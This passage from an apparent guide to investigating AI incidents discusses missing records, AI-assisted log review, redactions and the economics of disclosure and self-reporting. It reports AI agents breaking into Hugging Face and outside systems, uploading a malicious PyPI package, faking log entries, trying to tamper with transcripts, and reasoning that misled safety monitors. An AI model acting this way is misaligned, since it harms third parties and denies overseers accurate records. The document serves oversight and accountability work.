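These calculations also assume that the missing records are much like the rest. A random sample can easily reveal that two thirds of the transcripts are absent, but it will very probably miss the removal of a single one. To detect that, the investigator has to look up particular records, such as the transcripts of the agents that others mention most often and of the agents responsible for each step forward in the attack.

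### Records missing from both sources

Comparing two sources cannot reveal a record that is missing from both. OpenAI had found most of the final transcripts by searching for use of the main message board, and the team then checked them against messages from the same board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board could have been absent from both.

Agents also communicated in other places, including other parts of the same software store, an outside file-sharing service and datasets on Hugging Face itself. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages passing through the store. The team's scans suggested that little relevant communication took place elsewhere, but they could cover only agents whose transcripts the team already had.

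The second source can also have gaps. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system it ran on. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try and fail to delete messages, and thought it unlikely that the copy had changed in any way that mattered, but they had no transcripts from after 13 July to check this against.

Tracing in the opposite direction, from the transcripts to the board, can help here. The team used the transcripts to list important messages that agents had read or written. The list had about 110,000 messages, even though the board held only about 70,000 messages and files. The team attributed most of the excess to messages that agents had tried and failed to post, and some to double counting. That is probably right, but deleted messages would also produce an excess, so a team with more time should take a sample of the extra messages and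 find out what happened to each.

A better remedy is a third source with different gaps. An investigator could sample actions from Hugging Face's own reconstruction of the attack and look for each one in the transcripts, which would expose attackers that had not used the board. OpenAI also says it preserved the storage of the software store when it took the compromised version offline on 5 July. If the earlier messages survive there, someone could run the same tracing test on the weeks before the attack, which the transcripts barely covered.

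### When a company searches its own records

A developer searching its own records can miss incidents because it leaves relevant records out of the search. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day the company had identified three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found another set of runs with internet access that the review had missed. One of those runs contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

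Anthropic says it relied on AI agents for the July search because it wanted to disclose quickly. The 141,006 runs in that search did not include the missing ones, though a reader could easily take the figure for the total. Even a perfect reading of them would have found only three incidents. When a developer says how many records it reviewed, the investigator should ask how many there were to begin with and how the rest were ruled out. The gap came to light when the company had to prepare data for an outsider, before the outsider had read any of it.

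The second, far wider search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else of similar or worse severity.

This is only partly reassuring. A search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. The first stage also discarded about 98% of the transcripts before Claude saw them. Sampling the discards would not help much. Even if 3,000 of them contained no incidents, the rule of three means that up to one in every thousand discards could still contain one, which is more than 400,000 transcripts. For events this rare, a better test is to plant realistic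 made-up incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds.

Anthropic changed its explanation as well as its count. In July the company called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). It based this largely on the models' written reasoning, in which they kept describing the real internet as a simulation. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

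Experiments had undermined the first account. Staff edited the evidence Claude Mythos 5 saw in its transcript, then re-ran the model from chosen points. When the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Staff also showed separate copies of the model individual outputs it had received during the incident, without the preceding context, and the copies were much more likely to interpret them as coming from a real system. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness.

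To its credit, the company corrected itself publicly. But the July explanation did not depend on missing data, since the Mythos 5 transcript was available all along and accurately recorded what the model wrote. An investigator can use a complete and authentic log to establish what a model did and what reasons it gave, but testing those reasons usually takes experiments on the model.

Developers sometimes bring in a contractor to check their work. For example, OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings about the Hugging Face attack. Such a contractor may well catch errors of analysis, but it is less likely to notice missing records unless it can compare the developer's data with evidence the developer did not choose.

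### Records that the developer does not control

Investigators can check a developer's data against victims' logs, but many victims do not know that anything happened. Anthropic could reach two of the three organisations affected by the incidents it disclosed in July, and neither had detected the intrusion. An absence of complaints is therefore weak evidence that an AI system stayed within its limits.

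Other organisations may hold records that can be used to check part of the developer's account. In one incident Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. PyPI, the email provider where the model opened an account and the security firm whose database it entered could each confirm part of what happened. So could Irregular, the contractor that built the test and has been conducting its own investigation. Investigators should send preservation requests to all such organisations in the first few days, since most have no reason to keep the records otherwise.

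An investigator needs accurate times to compare records from different organisations. OpenAI's transcripts had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues estimated these from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, filling in the times between. They tested the method by hiding a known time and predicting it from the known times around it. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates fell within five minutes, although the worst was about nine hours off. This test somewhat overstated the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster. The team therefore also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions, and the team's estimates were within a few minutes of them.

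With timestamps that accurate, an investigator can line up a transcript with a victim's log and ask about any action that appears in only one of them. AI agents may tamper with their own records, so the comparison is worth making even when nobody doubts the developer's honesty. Tamper-evident records, covered in "Keeping records with an independent custodian", would make the comparison quicker.

### Recovering crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

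Forensic recovery means extracting data directly from a device's storage, including files that its software has marked for deletion. It can disprove a developer's statement that a record does not exist, as it did in a lawsuit over a car crash.

On 25 April 2019 a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a parked car in Key Largo, Florida. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The car compiled a "snapshot" of data from its cameras and software, which could be turned into a video showing what the system had detected. In May 2023 the plaintiffs in a lawsuit against Tesla over the crash began asking the company for this data.

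According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla said it had looked for the snapshot under two identifiers, one for the car's Autopilot computer and one for the trip. Tesla said it found neither and concluded that the car had never sent the file. The plaintiffs took the dispute to two court hearings in 2024, and Tesla maintained that it had nothing more to produce.

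But the Florida Highway Patrol still had the car's control units, and the plaintiffs obtained them in August 2024. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot unit to see what it contained. A hacker advising the plaintiffs, known online as greentheonly, strongly opposed this. An expert witness later explained that starting the unit triggers automatic processes, which can include software updates, and that these put the stored data at risk. The hacker instead worked from a forensic copy. Within minutes he found the snapshot and confirmation that Tesla had received it moments after the crash.

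Tesla then acknowledged that the data had been on its servers all along. The recovered file gave the plaintiffs their evidence, but the confirmation of receipt proved Tesla's statement wrong. Whenever one system sends records to another, investigators of AI incidents can look for similar traces, such as upload confirmations, transfer logs and storage invoices.

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had deliberately hidden the snapshot and tried to destroy it, and they had some grounds for suspicion. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, a manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the central copy. After finding contradictory evidence, Tesla also withdrew a technician's statement that he had never powered on the Autopilot unit during a police visit in 2019. But Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld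 or destroyed anything on purpose. In April 2025 she called the failure negligent and ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining and testing the data.

In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% liable and awarded $243 million against it. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in February that the judge had refused to overturn the verdict. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief in July asking the appeals court to vacate the verdict, lists the appeal as pending. At trial, the plaintiffs said the recovered data showed that the car had failed to warn the driver, and Tesla said the data showed that an attentive driver would have had time to react.

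When a developer says that it has no such record, an investigator should ask where it looked and whether a file could exist without appearing in the index. Tesla may have sincerely believed its answer for well over a year. The plaintiffs could disprove it only because the police had kept a piece of hardware that Tesla did not control. An agent running in a developer's data centre usually leaves no evidence outside the developer's control, except on any outsiders' machines it reached. Recovering data from cars is also getting harder, according to the hacker, who told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

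### Using AI to read the logs

Once investigators have made the data as complete as they can, they need to read them. Wijk and colleagues used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. They ran twelve searches over the full set, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or trying to alert them. The model listed relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the top-rated entries and a random selection, and wrote up their findings. The results came to well over a thousand pages.

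The model made many mistakes. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the team did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. An early search for deception missed all the faked log entries, and a later search designed to find them still missed several cases. There were false positives too. A search for agents that had considered alerting humans returned 10 cases, only 3 to 6 of which were real. Results also depended on how strictly the model interpreted the question. It classed at least 20% of agents as clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, while looser versions of the search gave about 50%.

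The AI reviewer's summaries could also understate misconduct. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewer, asked to check the first one's work, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved.

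GPT-5.6 Sol was also reviewing an attack in which it had taken part. Using a model from another company would remove that conflict of interest, but that model could still be misled. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that rely on a model's written reasoning would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify its surroundings as simulated and its actions as causing no real harm.

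Investigators can reduce this risk by giving one AI reviewer the full transcript and another only the actions and their results. Anthropic's experiment with isolated outputs suggests that the second reviewer would be harder to persuade. People can then read the cases where the reviewers disagree.

People should spot-check a random sample of the transcripts the AI reviewer marked as clean as well as the ones it flagged, because reading only the flagged ones will reveal false alarms but no misses. If they read 100 of the transcripts marked as clean and find no misses, the rule of three says that up to about 3% of all the transcripts marked as clean could still be misses, at 95% confidence. For rare behaviour, planted examples work better, as they do for checking a company's own searches. It also helps to have people read and label a few full transcripts before the AI review starts, so that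 its output does not influence them.

Every factual claim in an AI-written summary should come with an exact quotation and its location in the log. Ordinary software can then check that the quotation is there, which would catch invented ones with little effort. It would not catch a real quotation with a misleading explanation, like the one about the malicious code, so a person still has to read the passages around the quotations that support the main findings. Wijk and colleagues tried to do this and found it slow, because the agents' messages made little sense without a lot of context. They think a careful human reader with enough time would have avoided most of the model's errors. When a finding relies on an AI count that nobody had time to check, they say so beside the figure, and other investigators should do the same.

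## What to infer from withheld and redacted material

Even after these checks, an investigator will usually know of some material that the developer has withheld, and may suspect that there is more. Both the investigator and readers of the report have to decide how far to hold these gaps against the developer. Economists concluded in 1981 that people in this position should assume the worst. The conditions under which that inference fails are a good guide to what an investigator should ask for.

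### Why silence can count as bad news

In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom asked what a buyer should infer when a seller could prove a product's quality but chooses not to. Their argument, known as unravelling, also applies to incidents. Suppose an incident is equally likely to have any severity from 1 (trivial) to 5 (grave). The developer holds a record that proves the severity and wants the investigator to believe it is as low as possible.

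1. If every developer stays silent, the investigator can only assume the average, which is 3.
2. Developers with a 1 or a 2 now look worse than they are, so they hand over their records.
3. Only developers with a 3, 4 or 5 are still silent, so the investigator assumes 4. This gives a developer with a 3 a reason to disclose.
4. The silent group shrinks to the 4s and 5s, with an average of 4.5, and the 4s disclose too.
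5. The investigator takes silence to mean 5, and is right.

Each of these developers discloses voluntarily, to avoid being mistaken for the worse cases that remain undisclosed. Only a developer with a 5 has nothing to gain by disclosing.

### Where the argument breaks down

Unravelling depends on several conditions, and AI incidents can violate all of them.

The investigator has to know that the developer has the record, but often neither side knows. Anthropic took weeks to realise that its files contained a fourth incident, and OpenAI took until mid-August to produce most of the relevant transcripts.

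The record also has to be genuine and complete. A developer that can choose which transcripts to show may hand over 80 genuine ones and withhold the rest. The investigator could assume the worst case consistent with those 80, but can't work out how bad that is without knowing how many were withheld. Agents that fake their own logs make this condition even harder to meet.

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that the unravelling stops partway if disclosure has a fixed cost. Suppose severity is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and handing over a record hurts the developer as much as a rise of 0.1 in the investigator's estimate, perhaps because competitors learn something from it. The developer then withholds the worst fifth of its records. The investigator infers an average severity of 0.9 for withheld records, so disclosing a record of severity 0.8 lowers the estimate by 0.1, which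 exactly offsets the harm of disclosing it. If that harm doubles, so does the share withheld.

Investigators can infer that a withheld record is bad news only if they and the developer agree on what counts as bad news. A record showing that a model found an ingenious way out of its test environment may alarm a regulator and impress an investor. If the developer withholds that record, an outsider can't tell which audience the developer had in mind.

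Finally, the investigator has to be sceptical of silence, and the developer has to expect that scepticism. Otherwise keeping quiet pays.

### When the developer may have nothing to disclose

In Ronald Dye's 1985 model, investors don't know whether a company's manager has information. A manager who has none can't prove it, so a manager with bad information can pretend to have none. In the same way, a developer with a damaging log of an incident can tell an investigator that it has no log.

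In an illustrative version, severity is again equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and the developer holds a record with probability *q*. Call the investigator's estimate after silence *t*. A developer withholds any record worse than *t*, because silence makes it look better than the truth would. For the investigator's estimate to be correct on average, *t* must equal the average severity among all silent developers. Some of them have no record. They make up 1 − *q* of all cases, with an average severity of ½. The others are hiding a record worse than *t*. They make up *q*(1 − *t*) of all cases, with an average severity of (1 + *t*)/2. So:

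*t* = [(1 − *q*) × ½ + *q*(1 − *t*) × (1 + *t*)/2] ÷ [(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *t*)]

This simplifies to *qt*² − 2*t* + 1 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is *t* = (1 − √(1 − *q*))/*q*. At *q* = 0.75 the square root is 0.5, so *t* is two thirds and the developer withholds the worst third of its records.

| Chance that a record exists (*q*) | Severity to assume from silence (*t*) | Share of records withheld | Silent developers that are hiding a record |
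|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.59 | 41% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 33% | 50% |
| 0.96 | 0.83 | 17% | 80% |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 9% | 90% |

At *q* = 0.75, half of the silent developers have no record. An investigator could still extract every existing record by announcing that silence will count as severity 1, the worst possible, because any developer with a record would then do better to show it. But the quarter of developers that have no record would also get that rating, although their incidents are only of average severity. At *q* = 0.99, this would happen to one developer in a hundred.

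Suspicion therefore works well only when investigators can also prove what records exist, and they should put as much effort into that proof as into suspicion. Useful proof includes lists of test runs, gaps in file numbering, and traces like those that exposed Tesla's mistake. Rule-makers can raise *q* for every incident at once by imposing the duties described in "What developers should be required to log".

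The withheld share falls slowly, though, and *q* would have to reach 99.99% to bring it down to 1%. The worst incidents are also the last to be disclosed, so even good record-keeping leaves some need for the audits and informants that later sections describe.

### Whether people are sceptical enough

Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested unravelling in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (2021). In each round, a sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and either reported it truthfully or left the report blank. A guesser then guessed the number. The guesser earned more for a closer guess and the sender earned more for a higher guess, so a low number was bad news for the sender. If people behaved as Grossman and Milgrom predicted, senders would report every number above 1 and guessers would read a blank as 1.

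Senders reported high numbers but often withheld low ones. Withholding helped them because guessers, on average, overestimated the withheld numbers. The senders' stated beliefs about what guessers would do were accurate on average, which suggests that they withheld deliberately. Guessers became more sceptical when they learned the true number after each round.

Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo (2012) studied films that distributors had withheld from critics before release. These films took roughly 10 to 30% more at the American box office than comparable films that critics had seen, which suggests that many cinema-goers didn't ask why there were no reviews.

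A professional investigator is probably warier than a student in an experiment or someone choosing a film. But investigators seldom find out what a developer withheld, so their work doesn't give them the practice that taught the guessers to be sceptical. They could get some of that practice from old cases in which the withheld record later surfaced.

### When a court may assume the worst

Courts call this kind of reasoning an adverse inference, and they limit it tightly. Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers lost electronic records. It applies if a company should have kept a record for a lawsuit that was under way or foreseeable, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and can't restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures to repair the harm. But the judge may presume that the record was unfavourable, or let a jury do so, only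 after finding that the company intended to deprive its opponent of it. Before the current rule took effect in December 2015, some courts allowed an adverse inference when the company had only been negligent.

The Tesla case would have failed this test on two counts, because the plaintiffs recovered the snapshot and the judge found negligence rather than intent. But if the record still exists and a company disobeys an order to produce it, the judge can treat the disputed facts as proved without finding that the company meant to hide anything.

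English judges draw inferences from missing witnesses more as a matter of common sense, but they too require some evidence first. In *Wisniewski v Central Manchester Health Authority* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that there must be some evidence on the point, however weak, before a witness's absence can strengthen it. A good explanation for the absence can defeat the inference.

American trade officials have a lower threshold for drawing adverse inferences, which may suit an AI regulator better. When the Department of Commerce investigates whether a foreign company is selling goods at unfairly low prices, that company holds most of the figures. The department may draw an adverse inference if the company has not cooperated to the best of its ability. In *Nippon Steel v. United States* (2003), a federal appeals court held that the failure to cooperate need not be intentional, and that carelessness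 or poor record-keeping can be enough. Under such a standard, a developer can't improve its position by keeping bad records.

A safety investigator who is not deciding liability has no such threshold to meet, but should still separate what a missing record probably contained from why it is missing. At OpenAI, the last transcripts to arrive contained the faked commands, and Tesla's snapshot helped the plaintiffs. In both cases, an investigator would have been correct in assuming that the missing data were unfavourable, but the evidence did not show that the company had hidden them on purpose.

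### Testing a developer's reasons

Developers have good reasons to withhold some things. Anthropic says that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. An investigator can usually test such a reason by asking for a version of the material that would not help malicious actors or reveal commercially sensitive details.

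| Reason | What it can fairly cover | What to ask for instead |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Instructions for an attack that would still work | The same material once the developer has fixed the flaw, with a date |
| Privacy | Names and messages of users or staff | The records with codes in place of names |
| Trade secrets | Training methods, computing budgets | Ranges or ratios, or supervised reading by someone who doesn't work for a competitor |
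| Legal privilege | Advice from lawyers about the incident | The underlying facts and logs, which do not become privileged when a lawyer receives them |

Claims of legal privilege need care, because companies often have their lawyers commission the technical report on a breach. Capital One did this after a data theft in 2019, but a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over the report, written by the security firm Mandiant, because the bank would have wanted much the same report without any lawsuit. To test a privilege claim, an investigator can ask who else received the report and whether the developer commissions similar ones after minor incidents.

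The investigator should ask for a log of everything that stays withheld. American litigants already have to describe each document they withhold as privileged in enough detail for the other side to assess the claim. Since *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), federal agencies have had to produce a similar index when they resist a request under freedom of information law. For an AI incident, each entry could give the type of record, its date and length, the model involved, the question it bears on, the reason for withholding it, and the person who made that decision. In Dye's model, the log raises *q* to 1 for every item on it, because the developer can no longer pretend not to have that item. The log also lets the investigator see when a reason for withholding is weak. A dishonest developer can leave items off, so the investigator should test the log for completeness like any other dataset.

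A log doesn't show what the withheld items contain. To find out, someone both sides trust has to read them. Judges read disputed documents in private, and outside evaluators have started to do the same with AI developers' reports. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both the full draft and the redacted one. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the evaluators had access to five passages missing from the public version, as well as to a private supplement that included an internal review.

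Anthropic's next risk report showed the value of such a reader. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the August public version that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and called that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". The public sentence was defensible, but it left out doubt that would have changed how people read it, and nobody could have discovered the omission from the public version alone.

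### How to read a redaction statement

METR now publishes redaction statements with its reviews. In one, Wijk and colleagues wrote that, except where their report notes otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They explain that the statement concerns important cuts that they and OpenAI could not agree how to describe. Other cuts are visible in the text. They use curly brackets for reasoning they had to paraphrase and "[big]" for part of one agent's name, and they note in a footnote that OpenAI removed some figures. A reader can therefore see roughly where material is missing and judge whether it mattered.

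Readers learn less from other statements. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the risks of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, has only one such sentence for all four companies. A short list of the redactions would be more informative and needn't reveal secrets. When a reader asked about METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Sato, who answered for METR, listed what had been redacted: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He added that none of these redactions had affected the conclusions.

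A statement that nothing was cut can also be less reassuring than it looks. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reported no redactions and no changes to their conclusions. But Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, under terms that predate the access it announced in October. If a company can veto a review without anyone announcing it, the public sees only the reviews the company allowed, and would see a run of clean statements whether or not the company had vetoed others. Jurkovic and colleagues also worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, so they could not say what the company had left out of it.

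Before relying on a redaction statement, a reader should find out whether the developer had a veto, what the evaluator had seen, and who judged which cuts were important. Evaluators could help by also stating, for each main conclusion, whether the redacted evidence made them more or less confident in it. METR's statements show whether a finding depended on hidden evidence, and adding the direction of its effect would rarely reveal a trade secret.

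### Anthropic's redactions in November 2026

The hardest case so far is METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, because Anthropic cut most of the key evidence from it. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. Bot Mutiny describes a table in which METR listed what it had seen but could not discuss, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it cut the material because it could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, and arguably a safety reason as well as a commercial one, since Anthropic wants the industry to slow down. METR recorded the reason without endorsing it. According to Brinsa, METR added that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

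Drawing an adverse inference from the redactions on top of METR's conclusion would be a mistake, because METR saw the redacted evidence and had already taken it into account. Marking Anthropic down again would count that evidence twice. It is also unclear whether the evidence counts against Anthropic. METR writes that much of the material had several plausible interpretations, and evidence of very fast progress would worry a regulator but please a shareholder.

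Readers have lost the ability to check METR's reasoning, and the loss is larger for some conclusions than for others. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. The published benchmark analysis gives 1.9 times, or 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumptions, so the withheld evidence doesn't seem to have changed the main estimate much. METR also estimated that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Readers have much less evidence for checking that figure and must mostly trust the evaluators, though METR itself treats it as substantially uncertain.

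An adverse inference is more reasonable about evidence that METR did not see. Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. The company surely has some record of its computing use, so *q* is close to 1. Commercial sensitivity explains why Anthropic might not want the figures published, but it doesn't explain as well why METR couldn't see them privately, since METR was already reading other sensitive data. Anthropic may also have dropped the check because time was short or "safety" was hard to define. A fair reader might tentatively conclude that the split was probably less flattering than Anthropic would like.

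Some people doubt that private review by a trusted evaluator is enough. Cotra, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, argued in September that safety standards cannot rest on opaque judgment. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she points out that the science of losing control of AI is at an early stage and has no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to escape human control. Investors can rely on a financial auditor's opinion without seeing the working papers partly because accountants largely agree on how to do an audit. AI evaluators have no such agreement yet, so other researchers need to see the evidence to find mistakes and improve the methods.

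### The UK committee's request

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, as chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report by 4 December. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* that Byrne said Anthropic could instead justify each redaction individually. Those justifications would have amounted to a log of withheld items.

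Anthropic provided neither. White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on the day of the deadline. She gave one reason for all the redactions, that the information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this a trade-off the company was still assessing.

Byrne wrote back to White the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that a parliamentary committee could still see it in private. Anthropic's stated reason for withholding the material mostly doesn't apply to a confidential copy, since competitors could learn something from it only if it leaked. The company could reduce that risk by letting members read the report in a secure room without taking copies. If Anthropic refuses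 this as well, it will need a better explanation than the one it has given so far.

The committee has few ways to force a company to comply. Commons committees have a formal power to send for papers, and in 2018 one used it to obtain internal Facebook documents from an American businessman visiting London. But Parliament has no practical way to punish a company that refuses, and Byrne's second letter is a polite request that doesn't mention the power.

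## When a developer gains by reporting its own incident

An investigator can challenge a redaction only after learning that an incident happened. If no outsider has noticed the incident, the developer decides whether an investigation ever starts. Economists began modelling self-reporting in the early 1990s, mostly by polluters. They found that offenders will report themselves if they expect to lose no more by reporting than by keeping quiet.

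### From Becker's fines to self-reporting

The theory builds on Gary Becker's 1968 paper on crime and punishment, in which offenders compare what they gain from an offence with the expected sanction, which is the sanction multiplied by the chance of receiving it. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) illustrates his argument with two fines. A $4,000 fine with a 25% chance of detection costs an offender $1,000 on average, and so does a $10,000 fine with a 10% chance. The second deters just as well and costs less to enforce, because the authority doesn't have to catch as many people.

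In Becker's model, offenders can't report themselves. Arun Malik (1993) and, independently, Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) added that option. In Kaplow and Shavell's basic model, an offender who reports pays a sanction *r*, and the authority doesn't check any further. An offender who stays silent pays a larger sanction *S* with probability *p*. Unless offenders have strong feelings about risk, they report whenever *r* ≤ *pS*.

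Suppose the penalty for concealing an incident is $100 million and the developer has a 10% chance of being caught. Concealment then costs the developer $10 million on average, so it will report the incident if the cost of reporting, *r*, is $10 million or less.

A 90% discount for reporting leaves deterrence unchanged. When a developer decides how much to spend on precautions, an incident has an expected cost of 10 whether the developer plans to report it or hide it, so the same precautions are worth paying for. Kaplow and Shavell show that this also holds for accidents, such as a chemical spill that a firm tried to prevent and then reports. If the authority cut *r* to 2, developers would still report, but they would take less care because an incident would cost them only 2.

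Kaplow and Shavell prove that self-reporting brings two gains. First, the authority doesn't need to check developers that have already reported. Suppose it checks 10% of 1,000 developers. If 200 of them report incidents, it can check 10% of the other 800, which saves 20 checks without changing anyone's incentives. Second, developers that report face less risk. If a sanction of 100 would bankrupt a small company, the company would much rather pay 10 for certain than face a 10% chance of that sanction, and it might pay somewhat more.

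Self-reporting saves the authority more work when it already knows about the harm and is looking for the culprit, because one confession ends the search. The Hugging Face attack was briefly such a case. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing.

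Self-reporting also has a cost, because the authority must process a payment from everyone who reports instead of only from those it catches. At a discovery probability of 10%, Kaplow and Shavell's formula implies that processing a payment must cost less than a ninth as much as a check, or the scheme loses money. This is a good reason not to demand reports of trivial incidents. But the only benefit of a report that the formula includes is the check it replaces. A developer's report on a serious AI incident may also contain evidence that no check would have found, and may warn victims in time to limit the damage.

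### What the developer loses besides the fine

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a sanction is all an offender has to fear. An AI developer also faces the collateral cost, *c*, of lawsuits, lost sales and delays once an incident becomes known. It pays this cost for certain if it reports publicly, and with probability *p* if it stays silent. So it reports only if:

*r* + *c* ≤ *p*(*S* + *c*)

Suppose *c* is 20 in the illustrative case. Silence now has an expected cost of 12, which is 10% of 120. Reporting costs 20 even if the authority cancels the sanction completely, so the developer keeps quiet. To get the report without changing deterrence, the authority would have to set *r* at −8, which means paying the developer 8 for reporting, and few legislatures would vote for that.

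With *r* at zero, there are two other ways to make reporting worthwhile:

- Raise the discovery probability to *c*/(*S* + *c*), which is 20/120, or one in six.
- Raise the sanction for concealment to *c*/*p* − *c*, which is 200 − 20, or 180.

Going further leaves room to impose some sanction on developers that report. The table shows the largest *r* at which the developer in the illustrative case would still report.

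| Discovery probability | Largest *r* if *S* = 100 | Largest *r* if *S* = 180 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | No report, even at zero | 0 |
| One in six | 0 | 13 |
| 25% | 10 | 30 |
| 50% | 40 | 80 |

A discount on the fine, the easiest incentive for a rule-maker to offer, may therefore not be enough to persuade a developer to report. Raising *p* takes audits or informants, and raising *S* may run into a legal cap. California's law on advanced AI, for example, limits penalties to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If reporting an incident would cost a developer $20 million in lawsuits and lost sales, a $1 million penalty would change its decision only if it thought the incident was at least 95% likely to be discovered anyway.

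Confidential reporting avoids part of this problem. If a report makes the public no more likely to learn of the incident, the developer faces the same expected collateral cost whether or not it reports, so the original rule, *r* ≤ *pS*, applies again. Even imperfect secrecy helps. In the illustrative case with *r* at zero, the developer does no worse by reporting as long as the chance of the report becoming public is no more than 60%, since 60% of 20 is 12. But victims and other developers may then learn nothing about the incident. The authority could warn the victims itself and publish the technical fault without naming the developer, although people might guess which one it was because there are so few leading developers.

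A developer may also lose more if it is caught hiding an incident than if it reports the incident itself. This extra loss would have to be large to change the developer's decision. In the illustrative case, the collateral cost after a failed concealment would have to reach 100, five times the usual figure, before the developer would report under a full amnesty.

The right discount also depends on when the developer reports. Kaplow and Shavell recommend a large reduction for someone who confesses when the police have little evidence, and a small one once they have a lot. Suppose a victim has gone to the police, raising the probability of discovery to 80%. Silence would now cost the illustrative developer 96, so it would report even if *r* were 76. A full amnesty at that stage would give up most of the sanction unnecessarily.

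### Paying to stay hidden

Developers can also lower the probability that an incident is discovered. Robert Innes added this avoidance effort to the model in 2001. An AI developer might delete logs early, tell few employees what happened, or discuss the incident only with its lawyers.

Suppose the illustrative developer can halve the discovery probability to 5% by spending 3 on hiding the incident. Silence then costs it 3 plus 5% of 120, or 9, instead of 12. That spending benefits no one else. Innes argued that avoiding it is a further benefit of self-reporting, because a developer that intends to report has no reason to hide anything.

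But avoidance also makes it harder to get the developer to report. With *S* at 180, hiding the incident costs 3 plus 5% of 200, or 13, which is less than the 20 that reporting would cost, so the developer hides it. The sanction would have to be 320 for hiding to cost as much as reporting. If the authority raised the discovery probability instead, and the same spending still halved it, the probability would have to reach about 28%, well above the one in six needed without avoidance.

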